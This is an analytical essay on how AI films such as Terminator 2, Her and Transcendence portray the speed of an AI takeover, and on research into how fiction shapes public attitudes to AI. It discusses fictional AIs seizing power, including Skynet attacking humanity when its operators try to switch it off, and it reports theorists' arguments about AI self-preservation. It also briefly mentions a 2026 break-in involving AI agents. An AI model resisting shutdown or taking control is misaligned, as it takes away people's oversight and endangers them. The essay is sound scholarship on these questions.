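AI films reach far more people than novels like *Accelerando*. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang et al., 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of people had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. If stories have given the public an idea of how fast machines might overtake people, much of it has probably come from films. *Terminator 2*, *Her* and *Transcendence* all depict something close to a singularity and give some idea of how long it takes.

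### Twenty-five days in August

In James Cameron's *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a robot from the future explains in a short speech how the machines will take over. A company called Cyberdyne develops a new kind of microprocessor and within three years becomes the largest supplier of military computers. Its computers fly stealth bombers without crews and have a perfect record. The government then pays for Skynet, a system that replaces human decisions in strategic defence.

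In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*, Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it fires nuclear missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian response will kill its enemies at home. Three billion people die, about half the world's population at the time, and the survivors are still fighting Skynet's machines in 2029.

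The 25 days from activation to self-awareness are about 600 hours, six times the hundred hours Vinge gave for a hard takeoff but well within the "few months" he also allowed. The robot says that Skynet learns at a "geometric rate", which means only exponential growth. Over 25 days, Skynet's ability would grow 33 million-fold if it doubled every day, but about twelvefold if it doubled every week.

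The film fits less well with the other half of Vinge's definition, a lack of obvious precursors. Crewless bombers and a new defence system are fairly conspicuous precursors, though people take them as signs of success. Only Sarah Connor raises the alarm. She learned about the future from a time traveller, and the authorities have locked her in a psychiatric hospital.

The war is also hard to classify. Skynet's mind develops in under a month, which is a hard takeoff in intelligence. But 32 years later Skynet still hasn't wiped out humanity and is losing the war, so it never completes its takeover of the world.

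Like the novelists who write about a sudden singularity, Cameron makes the quick start easier to accept by removing a step. Nobody has to invent the crucial technology, because Cyberdyne's engineers get their ideas from the damaged chip of a robot that came back from the future in the first film.

### A few months with Samantha

Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013) is a love story about Theodore, a lonely man, and Samantha, his computer's operating system. She chooses her name after reading a book of baby names in two hundredths of a second. If a person needs five hours to read that book, Samantha reads about 900,000 times as fast.

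Samantha starts out curious and a little unsure of herself. Later, she and other operating systems recreate the dead philosopher Alan Watts as an artificial mind, and she communicates with him without words. She eventually admits that she is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them. The operating systems write an upgrade that lets them run without matter, and then they all leave.

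Jonze gives no dates, but the story seems to take months. By Vinge's looser definition, *Her*, like *Terminator 2*, is closer to a hard takeoff than a soft one, though it feels much gentler. Its likely trigger, a marketing success, is also on Vinge's list. Samantha tells Theodore from the start that she is always changing, but her users get almost no warning that she will leave.

It is hard to say when this transition starts. When Theodore first switches Samantha on, she is already superhuman in reading speed, but not in experience or confidence. If she thought as fast as she reads, three months would give her more than 200,000 years of human thinking. The outcome is also mild. Theodore and his neighbours are heartbroken, but their city is unharmed, and as far as the viewer can tell they could go back to ordinary software.

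### Two years in the desert

In Wally Pfister's *Transcendence* (2014), the AI researcher Will Caster tells an audience that a thinking machine would soon exceed the combined intelligence of everyone who has ever lived. He adds that some scientists call this the singularity. Anti-AI activists shoot him with a radioactive bullet, leaving him a few weeks to live. His wife, Evelyn, and a friend copy his mind into a computer before he dies, and Evelyn connects the copy to the internet.

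The uploaded Caster quickly makes a fortune on the financial markets and helps the authorities find the activists. Evelyn uses the money to build an underground data centre near a run-down desert town. Two years later, Caster can heal injured people with microscopic machines, which also let him control their bodies. The machines begin to spread through the world's air and water. The government and the surviving activists join forces against him, and a computer virus destroys him along with most of the world's electronic technology.

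Caster's abilities grow enormously within days, but he needs about two years to affect the physical world on a large scale. The film therefore begins as a hard takeoff and continues as a soft one, at the short end of the "years" Vinge gives for a soft takeoff. This is close to Max More's view that even a superintelligence would have to wait for builders and materials. People also have ample warning, since Caster predicts the event in public and government agents later visit the site.

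The film also leaves unclear which kind of singularity it shows. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) separates the arrival of superintelligent software from the improvement of human minds and complains that popular media confuse the two. Caster fits both categories if the copy is really him, but only the first if it isn't. His wife and friends disagree about whether it is him for most of the film.

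### What researchers have counted

Three films can't represent a whole genre, so researchers have also surveyed larger collections. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, drew on 300 works, both fictional and non-fictional, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- Immortality, and the fear of losing one's identity.
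- A life free of work, and the fear of becoming redundant.
- The fulfilment of one's desires, and the fear that people will no longer need each other.
- Power over others, and the fear that AI will turn against its makers.

Whether a hope turns into its paired fear depends on control. The three films fit this scheme: *Transcendence* is about the first pair, *Her* about the third and *Terminator 2* about the last. But none of the categories concerns speed. Machines could turn on their makers overnight or over several generations, and the fear would be the same. In *Orga is not Mecha*, the literary scholar Heffernan (2023) objects that such broad groups lose the historical and cultural detail of each story, and that mixing fiction with non-fiction hides the differences between the two. Her second objection matters here because a forecast and a film may describe the same uprising for different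 reasons.

In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (2021), Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues looked at 134 titles, including some television series, and identified 108 fictional robots. They chose works that were popular at the time and scored above 5 out of 10 on IMDb. They defined a robot as any artificial entity that senses and acts through technology, so Samantha and the uploaded Caster both count. They classified each robot by appearance, job, intelligence and behaviour towards people.

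Of the 108 robots, 74 had a human shape, and 68 of those could interact with people at close to a human level. Rebellion was less common than the reputation of these films suggests. Of the 59 robots that worked as servants or assistants, 49 were loyal to their owners. That count excludes soldiers, a separate group that includes the Terminators.

Later writers have overstated these findings. *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) describes the sample as the 134 most highly rated science fiction films on IMDb, but the cutoff was a score of only 5. It also credits the study with showing a common plot in which mistreated, self-aware machines come to threaten humanity. Saffari and colleagues discuss that plot and give examples, but don't report how many of the films use it.

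The sample has other limits, some of which the researchers point out. Nearly all the films are in English and most come from the United States and Western Europe, so Japanese animation is largely missing. About a third date from the five years before the study, and fewer than 6% from before 1980. The researchers meant to count each recurring robot in a series only once, but the *Terminator* series still supplies six of the 108 because each sequel introduces a new model.

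Other studies have addressed different questions. *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?* (Hudson, Finn and Wylie, 2023) combines an analysis of almost 100 recent works with expert interviews and a workshop to look for themes more useful to policymakers than the killer robot. *Engineering Robots as Cultural Products* (Ivascu, Mirea and colleagues, 2026) covers robots in cinema from 1924 to 2024, but its chart of the century shows how themes relate to one another and does not count plots.

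### A war nobody should have time for

Theorists who worry about superintelligence mostly don't expect a war like Skynet's. They disagree about how quickly AI will improve, but many think that a machine far cleverer than people would either win or fail quickly once it acted. A war lasting decades requires two sides of roughly equal strength, so if humans can hold out for 32 years and then win, Skynet is not far cleverer than they are.

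The motive is different too. Eden writes that nearly all serious accounts of the singularity attribute the danger to indifference, which he illustrates with how people treat animals. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave pigs. Hunters wiped out the sea mink without setting out to do so. An AI might harm people in the same way, as a side effect of pursuing something else. Stephen Hawking likewise said that the real risk was competence, not malice.

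Eden dismisses what he calls pulp "singularities" as unscientific. He says blockbusters have tied the word to a fairy tale about armies of hostile robots, and that critics then attack the films' plots as if researchers had proposed them. He defines a singularity as a combination of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. *Terminator 2* has acceleration and discontinuity, at least for a few weeks, but Skynet shows little sign of superintelligence in how it fights the war.

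His criticism applies better to the war than to the attack that starts it. Skynet first attacks because its operators are about to switch it off, and some theorists have argued that almost any goal would give an advanced AI a reason to preserve itself, even without hatred. Eden notes that this argument rests on several assumptions about how the AI works. Skynet seems malicious mainly later, when it hunts down survivors who can no longer switch it off.

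Filmmakers, like novelists, also need to keep their human characters busy, and a long war does that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of distortion a "good story bias", a preference for futures that make good plots. Some films, however, have no long war. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), American and Soviet defence computers join forces and quickly take control of the world to carry out their instructions to prevent war.

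### Robots that walk, software that copies

The other mismatch is that theorists usually picture superintelligence as software running in data centres, while more than two-thirds of the robots that Saffari and colleagues identified look like people. An actor can play a humanoid robot, and audiences can read its face. But according to the Goethe-Institut's *Fantasies, power and humanity*, science fiction films of the 1960s and 1970s concentrated on supercomputers with distorted voices and blinking lights, and cyborgs became prominent in the 1980s.

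An AI takeover seems slower when it depends on robot bodies. Factories have to build each robot soldier, which then has to walk to the battlefield, so an audience would expect to see an army coming. Software can copy itself in moments and be in thousands of places at once, as Samantha is in *Her*. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 had no bodies, so watching for robot soldiers would not have revealed them.

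The three films do this less than the genre as a whole. Skynet, Samantha and the uploaded Caster are all software, and Skynet's robots are only its weapons. But the robots get most of the screen time in *Terminator 2*, and newspapers illustrate articles about AI with the Terminator's metal skull because Skynet has no body to show.

Real machines have also developed in a different order from fictional ones. In 2021, Saffari and colleagues wrote that no real robot could yet speak as fluently as the robots in fifty-year-old films. Fluent speech, which had seemed the most fanciful part of those robots, has since arrived in chatbots that have no bodies.

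### If the films aren't about AI

Another defence of these films is that they were never meant as forecasts. In *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (2024), the political scientist Hermann reads Skynet as an image of totalitarian and exploitative systems that allow no dissent. She developed the idea in a 2023 article on AI in fiction. Her example is the 2020 television version of *Brave New World*, which replaces the human rulers of Aldous Huxley's novel with an AI called Indra. She also suspects that a new film of Franz Kafka's *The Trial* would turn its faceless court into an inscrutable AI.

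Reading the machines as a metaphor for oppression explains the long war better than calling it scientifically inaccurate does. Dictatorships can last for decades, and people who resist them sometimes win. A machine that killed everyone in an afternoon would be a poor metaphor for oppression, because nobody would be left to oppress. On this view, the war's 32-year length reflects how long tyranny can last and does not show how fast AI will develop.

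Heffernan goes further and argues that the fear of superintelligent machines itself comes from reading fiction literally. She believes this fear distracts people from the environmental and social damage the AI industry is already doing. She may be right about some people's fears. But the estimates of how quickly AI could speed up its own development rest on data about research and computing, so their strength doesn't depend on films like *The Terminator*.

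Metaphors can also mislead people who don't recognize them as metaphors. Heffernan quotes a warning from Hermann's 2023 article that it "can be problematic" to explain real AI through familiar science fiction plots. Eden would presumably agree, though he thinks the films get AI wrong, while Hermann thinks they are largely about something else. Neither would use them to estimate how long a takeoff might take.

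### Counting speed

Content analyses can show what films offer their audiences, but finding out what viewers take away requires surveys or experiments. Saffari and colleagues predict, from the number of sociable humanoid robots in films, that the public has come to expect such robots in real life, but they add that questionnaires would have to test this. Counting titles also gives a little-seen film the same weight as a widely remembered one.

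None of these studies reports how many films show a sudden transition and how many show a gradual one. Saffari and colleagues come closest. They assign each robot one of four levels of intelligence, from a tool under manual control to self-awareness, but they don't record how long it took to reach that level. A robot that was built self-aware and one that became self-aware over twenty years would receive the same code. These studies therefore can't show how often films depict a sudden takeover, which is the first thing needed to support the claim that films have taught people to expect one.

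Such a count would be possible, but the coders would need to agree on what to time. For *Terminator 2*, one coder might reasonably enter 25 days and another 32 years. It would be better to record separately how long the machine takes to surpass people, how long it then takes to change the world, and how much the public knows beforehand. For *Transcendence*, the first entry would be days and the second about two years. For many robot films, the first entry would be blank because the machines have already reached their full intelligence when the story begins.

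## What experiments show about the effect of stories

Someone who has seen every *Terminator* film may fear AI because of the films, or may have watched them out of an existing interest in dangerous machines. Researchers can separate these explanations by choosing at random who sees a story. Any later difference between the groups' opinions must then come from the story or from chance. Researchers have seldom done this with fiction about AI, and they have mostly asked whether people like or fear machines, not how quickly machines might overtake humans.

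### A film about a robot carer

Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, tested the effect of a full-length film on 56 undergraduates. They randomly assigned 29 to watch *Robot and Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and the humanoid robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), a comedy unrelated to robots, about three journalists and the inventor of a time machine. Both groups answered the same questions on scales from 1 to 5 after the film and again online about 16 days later.

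The robot film gave viewers a much clearer idea of what such robots are for. They scored one point higher on questions such as whether they could name chores that a robot could do for an elderly person, and the gap was still 0.97 points at the second survey. This effect is large and fairly lasting, but not surprising, since the film shows a robot looking after an old man.

But the film did not clearly make them more willing to use a robot themselves. The difference was 0.16 points at first and 0.12 later. Given the size of the groups, the first figure is compatible with anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two-thirds. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 0.7 points or more, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

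Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. The film gave people a clearer idea of a robot carer, those with a clearer idea were more likely to feel that such robots fitted their own principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. Multiplying the three links (1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79) gives an increase of 0.30 points. However, only the first link was tested by random assignment. The other two are correlations, which could exist because some people already liked the idea of robot carers before they saw any film.

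The total effect was smaller than this indirect one, so if the estimates are right, something else about the film reduced willingness by roughly 0.17 points. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a technology better can also put people off it. They add that a film that presents technology as a dangerous product of human arrogance might have had worse results for robots.

### Synthetic experience

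Fiction can also change what people believe to be true. After reading a story, people use statements from it, including false ones, to answer quiz questions about the real world. In an experiment by Rapp and others (2014), described by Appel and colleagues, readers still did this when the story had a fantastic setting, but less often than when it had an everyday one. Readers may find it easier to keep facts about dragons or starships separate from what they know about their own world. If so, a story set in the near future should influence beliefs more than one set fifty million years from now.

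In *Synthetic experiences*, the political scientists Daniel and Musgrave (2017) use the term "synthetic experience" for what a person takes from becoming absorbed in a story and later draws on much as they would draw on real knowledge. In *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, the editor of the journal that published their article explains that fictional narratives "mix with, and crowd out, factual knowledge". Someone who has never followed a military crisis but has read several thrillers about one may judge the next crisis partly by the thrillers.

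Daniel and Musgrave expect a single story to have only a slight effect and a lifetime of stories to have a larger one. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because an experiment in which one story changes nothing does not count against it. The political scientist Valerie Hudson raised another difficulty in the symposium *Popular Culture Matters* (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, 2019). People have many stories in their heads, and some contradict each other, so it is hard to say which ones shaped an opinion. *Her* and *Terminator 2*, for example, would push the same viewer toward different opinions.

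### Killer robots by another name

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter built on this idea in a 2018 article about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Opponents call these weapons "killer robots", and supporters accuse the opponents of using science fiction to frighten the public. Young and Carpenter used a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by the polling company YouGov, according to *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and AI.

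In the survey, some people read about "killer robots" where others read about autonomous weapons. Before giving their opinion of the weapons, half also answered questions about which science fiction films and series they had seen, while the other half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter report in Good Authority, a political science site, that neither the label nor the reminder of science fiction made a significant difference overall. Carpenter had earlier found that the campaign for a ban was no more or less popular when its name included the words "killer robots".

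People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they were asked about films first. The link with viewing is only a correlation, because people weren't randomly assigned to watch science fiction. The effect of asking about films first is better evidence, because the order of the questions was random. But that effect appeared only among the most devoted viewers, and it shows that a reminder of films can bring out an attitude, not that films created it.

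Young and Carpenter suggest that popular culture may have little influence on opinions about foreign policy, but their experiment can't show this because nobody in it watched or read a story. Both halves of the sample had grown up with the same films. If *The Terminator* had made every American a little more wary of armed machines, the two halves' answers would still have matched.

When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. This is some evidence against a strong influence, but people don't always know where their opinions come from, and they may prefer to credit a respectable source. The experiment does count against the accusation that prompted it, because Americans disliked these weapons just as much without the frightening name. Campaigners probably didn't create the opposition by using that name.

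### A picture of Skynet

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, showed people film images. In March 2020 they gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI. Some also read a sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read one saying that it could disrupt lives and "spell the end of humanity", and the rest read both or neither.

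Each person also saw one of three sets of pictures or none. One set showed the assistants Siri and Alexa, another showed two real household robots, and the third showed Skynet's logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the hostile AI from a 2015 *Avengers* film. Participants then rated their support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4.

Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the alarming one and 2.50 after neither. Only the difference between the hopeful and alarming sentences was statistically significant. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they seemed to strengthen the effect of a sentence that matched them. Support ranged from 2.22 among people who read the alarming sentence and saw the film villains to 2.70 among those who read the hopeful sentence and saw Siri and Alexa.

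These are the two most extreme of 16 combinations, with only about 120 people in each, so the half-point gap probably overstates the effect. Still, the result fits how newspapers use such pictures. A picture of a metal skull may have little effect alone but strengthen the effect of a headline that already warns of extinction. The participants saw still images, not films, so the experiment doesn't support Pintér's conclusion that science fiction films could fundamentally affect how far the public accepts AI.

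### Fiction compared with news

News articles have produced larger effects. In May 2024, researchers surveyed about 3,000 American adults and gave some of them a mock news article of roughly 400 words. One version described how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety and education, and the other described the harm it could do in the same areas. A control group read only a definition of AI.

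On a scale from 1 to 7, the favourable article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points, while the unfavourable one lowered it by 0.67. The unfavourable article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and made people less confident that science solves more problems than it creates. The favourable article changed neither of these.

The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They couldn't apply this rule to the control group, which had no article to read, so the groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they had read. This matters less when comparing the two article groups, because the rule applied to both.

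A rough way to compare the three experiments is to divide each difference by the length of its scale:

| Comparison | Outcome | Difference | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot film and control film | Willingness to use a robot carer | 0.16 points, possibly zero | 4% |
| Hopeful and alarming sentence | Support for AI | 0.18 points | 4.5% |
| Favourable and unfavourable article | Support for developing AI | 0.91 points | 15% |

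The table doesn't show that news is more persuasive than fiction. The articles argued for or against AI, which was also the subject of the survey, whereas *Robot and Frank* is about friendship and old age. The articles also contradicted each other, while the control film didn't present robots as good or bad. The alarming sentence was also nonfiction, but it had far less effect than the alarming article, so length and detail may matter more than whether a text is true.

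A fair comparison requires a story and a factual text on the same subject. Appel and colleagues describe one such experiment, published by Mara and Appel in 2015. People who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it did, apparently because the story made it seem more human. The story had the stronger effect, but the experiment measured feelings about one robot, which are different from support for developing AI.

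Factual messages can also change attitudes without describing AI in detail. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about agreement among scientists increased support for AI with social benefits. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Fiction can't easily use this kind of authority, because readers know that its scientists' opinions are made up.

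Stories may instead affect opinions that researchers don't think to ask about. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments on dystopian fiction, including one with passages and film clips from dystopian series. They found no evidence for the common belief that such stories make people lose trust in politics, but the stories did make people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. A story about an AI takeover might similarly leave readers no more afraid of AI but more willing to accept extreme measures against it, a change that a survey about fear alone would not detect.

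### Students who expected a takeover

Kumar and Rukmini (2024) came closer to asking about a singularity. According to Pintér, they surveyed 128 engineering students who had watched science fiction films and read an article about how people and robots interact. Of these, 77% thought that mechanization would fundamentally transform the world by 2030, and almost half considered a technological takeover realistic.

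Those figures are weak evidence of the films' effect because, as Pintér points out, nobody knows what the students thought beforehand. Engineering students in 2024 had many other reasons to expect rapid change, including the chatbots many of them presumably used. The question about 2030 also measures when students expect a change to be complete, not how long they expect it to take. A student could expect a transformed world by 2030 because AI will suddenly take over in 2029, or because decades of gradual change by machines will soon be complete.

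### How to test the effect of speed

None of these experiments varies whether an AI transition is sudden or gradual, and neither do the studies of the general public that Pintér reviews, so they can't show whether stories have taught people to expect a hard takeoff. Researchers could test this with two versions of the same story, in which an AI overtakes its makers and people end up safe but no longer in charge. The change would take a weekend in one version and fifteen years in the other.

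Both versions of the story need the same ending, because people often associate a hard singularity with disaster, and a story in which everyone dies might alarm readers whether the takeover is sudden or gradual. Both also need to give the same amount of warning. A character in each could predict the takeover ten years before it starts, so that readers of the sudden version don't also learn that such events come without notice.

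To compare fiction directly with non-fiction, two more groups would read the same events as a magazine forecast, without characters or dialogue. A fifth group would read a story unrelated to AI. Afterwards, everyone would estimate how long AI would need to go from matching the best human experts to far surpassing them, with answers ranging from hours to decades. They would estimate separately how long the rest of society would take to change. Finally, they would say whether governments should prepare now or can wait for clearer signs, since a belief about speed matters most if it affects that choice.

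Answers to Bingaman and colleagues' two sentences differed by 0.17 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small between any two versions, researchers would need about 540 people in each group, or 2,700 across five groups. If a third dropped out before a follow-up, they would have to start with about 4,000. A study of this size is feasible, since FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement* (2026) describes a sample of 8,255 American adults for research on how to talk about AI.

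The first follow-up could come after two weeks, as in the robot film experiment, and another after six months. Researchers should use a separate survey several weeks earlier to ask which AI films people have seen, because Young and Carpenter found that asking this can affect the answers of devoted fans.

Those earlier films would still complicate the results. If most people already expect a sudden takeover because of *The Terminator* and its imitators, another story about one will change their views little, while the gradual story may change them a good deal. The researchers might then wrongly conclude that stories of sudden takeover have no influence. They could check the control group's estimates, which would already be short if the films had this effect, but news and real advances in AI could also have shortened them.

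Testing one story also can't show the effect of decades of viewing. Researchers could send some participants a different story every week for several months, with sudden takeovers for one group and gradual ones for another. Using many stories would also make it less likely that one memorable character or badly written scene explained the result.

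## What surveys and interviews find about stories and expectations

Surveys and interviews can show whether people who watch more science fiction think differently about AI, and whether people mention films when they describe the future. They reach people who have already watched films for decades, but they can't separate the effect of that viewing from everything else in a person's life. Most surveys on this subject predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so few participants had ever talked to a capable AI system.

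### Science fiction fans and their support for AI

Science fiction fans liked AI more than other people did in a University of Delaware poll from March 2020. According to UDaily's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views*, 67% of Americans who often watched science fiction thought people should do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch it. Frequent viewers were also more likely to say that AI would do more good than harm. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if films about murderous machines had turned their audiences against AI.

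But the same poll found an identical gap for a habit unrelated to films. Of people who used voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, 63% supported developing AI, compared with 51% of those who didn't. Science fiction fans and voice assistant users may both be people who enjoy new technology. If so, that enthusiasm would explain both the fans' viewing and their opinion of AI, and the films might have no effect.

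Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, took a more detailed look at the same poll of 1,936 adults, which also contained Bingaman and colleagues' picture experiment. They adjusted for sex, age, education, income, ethnicity, politics, religious attendance, reliance on technology, deference to scientists, and how much people talked about technology and followed news about it. After these adjustments, the most frequent viewers of science fiction scored only about 0.12 points higher than the least frequent on a scale of support for AI from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

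Such adjustments can also remove part of a real effect. If films lead people to follow technology news, and the news makes them like AI, then comparing only people who follow the same amount of news leaves out that part of the films' influence. The adjusted figure is still better evidence than the raw percentages, because it compares fans with other people who share their interest in technology.

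The researchers surveyed 1,205 of the same people again about six months later. A person's opinion in September can't have caused their viewing in March, so a second survey helps to show which came first. People who watched a lot of science fiction in March did not clearly become more or less favourable to AI afterwards. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.1 points to a rise of nearly a quarter of a point among the most frequent viewers, relative to the least frequent. However, this method can detect only changes that happened between March and September 2020, so it would miss any earlier effect of films such as *The Terminator*, which came out in 1984.

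Brewer and colleagues did find changes among people who combined watching science fiction with following technology news or talking about technology. Among those who regularly followed technology news, predicted support for AI in the second survey was 2.89 for frequent viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for people who rarely or never watched it. However, frequent viewers who talked about technology nearly every day had lower predicted support (1.77) than those who seldom talked about it (2.65).

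The researchers suggest that favourable news coverage may reassure fans that the menacing machines are exaggerated, while people keep talking about those machines because they are more dramatic. Both explanations are guesses, since nobody recorded what people read or talked about. The combinations also added less than one percentage point to the share of differences in opinion that the analysis could explain. The predicted scores come from the extremes of each scale, which probably included few people, so the large gaps between them are weak evidence about a typical viewer.

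### The first thing that comes to mind

The survey also asked people to write down the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Science fiction came up in 11% of the answers. Only 35 people, fewer than 2%, mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet, and 56 mentioned a takeover or the end of the world. The most common single answer by far was "robots", given by 554 people.

Frequent viewers were more likely than others to mention a film or series, but no more likely to describe AI as something dangerous that might get out of control. People who followed technology news were more likely to describe it that way, though they were also more likely to describe it as progress. People who mentioned science fiction didn't support AI any less than others, but those who described AI in their own words as out of control or harmful supported it about a quarter of a point less.

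So a person can think of the Terminator first without being afraid of AI. The answers were mostly a word or two long, though, and someone who wrote "robots" may have been picturing the Terminator.

### Believing that the films are realistic

How realistic people find fictional AI may matter more than how much of it they watch. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*. People who thought films, series and games portrayed AI realistically were more likely to see it as a possible emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as something that would take jobs or be used for surveillance.

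This is closer to what critics of science fiction fear, since it concerns beliefs about what AI can do. But the influence could run in either direction, since people who already expect an AI apocalypse may find *Terminator 2* more realistic. Most people in the survey were optimistic about AI's future, about a third were unsure, and few thought AI could feel emotion.

People who often watch science fiction may also be both more supportive of a technology and more worried about it. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024), in *Artists or art thieves?*, surveyed 1,035 Americans in December 2022 about programs that generate images. On scales from 0 to 4, frequent viewers scored 0.39 points higher than infrequent ones on support for AI art, and 0.21 points higher on the belief that such programs would take artists' jobs and copy their styles.

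Knowledge of technology could explain both results. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of research on public opinion, concludes that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can also be more concerned about particular risks. If science fiction fans tend to know more about technology, they should show the same mix of optimism and concern even if they learned nothing from the films.

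A survey from February 2024 was about mind uploading, a topic closer to the singularity. The researchers asked 1,015 American adults whether they supported the technology and whether they thought people were likely to develop it. Average support was a little below the middle of the scale and average belief that it would happen was a little above, so many people apparently expected something they didn't want.

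On a scale from 0 to 4, support for uploading was nearly a full point higher among people who watched science fiction almost every day than among those who seldom watched it. Viewing had no clear overall link with the belief that uploading would happen, although people who felt more absorbed in what they watched considered it slightly more likely. People who closely followed science and technology news were considerably more likely to expect uploading. But the survey was done only once, so an interest in uploading could have led people to the films and the news. The survey also didn't ask when uploading might happen or how quickly it would change society.

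### What people in Britain had heard

For *Scary Robots*, published in 2019, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom. They turned the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in fiction and non-fiction into one-sentence predictions. The 85% of respondents who had heard of AI said which predictions they had come across in the media or in conversation, then rated how likely each was on a scale from 1 to 10. In the table, scores of 8 to 10 count as likely and 1 to 3 as unlikely.

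| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 48% | 5% |
| Replace people in jobs, relationships and socializing | 55% | 35% | 12% |
| Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 30% | 16% |
| Let people live forever | 19% | 19% | 28% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 12% | 30% |

The predictions people had heard most often were generally the ones they found most believable. This fits the idea that repeated stories shape expectations, but people also repeat plausible ideas more. One exception was the prediction that AI might strengthen the military through smarter weapons, which only 30% of people had heard but 42% thought likely.

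Cave and colleagues label the third prediction in the table "Uprising", but its wording doesn't mention a revolt. Someone could agree that computers might become "more powerful than us" while thinking of how fast they do arithmetic, so the 30% who found this likely were not all expecting a revolt like Skynet's. Still, far more people were concerned about the prediction (45%) than excited by it (7%).

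Of the 622 Britons who described how they would explain AI to a friend, 156 mentioned robots and only 14 mentioned a film, series or other story. That is about 2%, compared with 11% in the American survey. The questions probably account for much of the difference, because the Americans gave their first association. People may think of a film at once and still know that it isn't a good explanation.

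People with lower incomes and less education were less likely than better-off people to have heard of the idea of an uprising (39% against 47%), although the researchers had also expected tabloid newspapers, with their pictures of the Terminator, to have spread it. Women were less likely to have heard of it than men. The researchers suggest this is because science fiction was aimed at boys for most of its history, though they didn't ask anyone where they had heard the idea.

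More recent British polls are mostly about AI that people already encounter. NatCen, a social research organization, found that concern about five of six uses of AI rose between 2022/23 and 2024/25. The largest increase, from 44% to 59%, was for AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. NatCen also found that 72% of adults supported laws to regulate AI. A King's College London survey of more than 4,500 students, young adults, employers and members of the public found that seven in ten were worried about the economic effects of AI taking jobs, and more than half expected widespread unemployment (Euronews, May 2026). One in five believed this could lead to civil unrest.

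These polls ask different questions from *Scary Robots*, so they can't show whether fear of an uprising has grown or shrunk. They do show that people can be very worried about AI without thinking of killer robots. Losing work to machines is also an old theme in fiction, but in 2026 people can get that worry from news of job cuts alone.

### Sixty interviews in Budapest

The surveys mostly measure what people think will happen or whether they like AI. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, also asked people what they could imagine. They interviewed 60 university students aged 19 to 23 in Budapest, none of whom studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics or worked in computing. They conducted the first 30 interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025.

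The students first described a very good and a very bad future with AI and robots, 50 to 100 years ahead, without having to consider how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they said what they actually expected. The researchers could therefore tell when a student described a robot war in detail but thought it would never happen. In many surveys, that student would look frightened.

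Students easily described bad futures, such as robots fighting humans, machine dictatorships and people with nothing useful left to do. Many named *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. About a third of the students, including one who answered "Like the Matrix!", gave a title instead of a description and relied on the interviewer to know the plot.

Students found good futures much harder to describe. They hoped for better health care, better schools and more safety, but most said little about how people would live. The details they gave were usually about convenience, such as robots that would wash dishes, cook and clean, or homes that people would control by voice. Some students described good futures more fully, drawing on games, conversations, news about AI or the cheerful opening scenes of films in which things later go wrong. Across all 60 interviews,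 the researchers found only a few references to positive science fiction, namely *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*.

More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. A smaller group said the good future was easier, but the researchers suspect that some of them were being hopeful. One said a good future was easier to imagine because he wanted it to happen.

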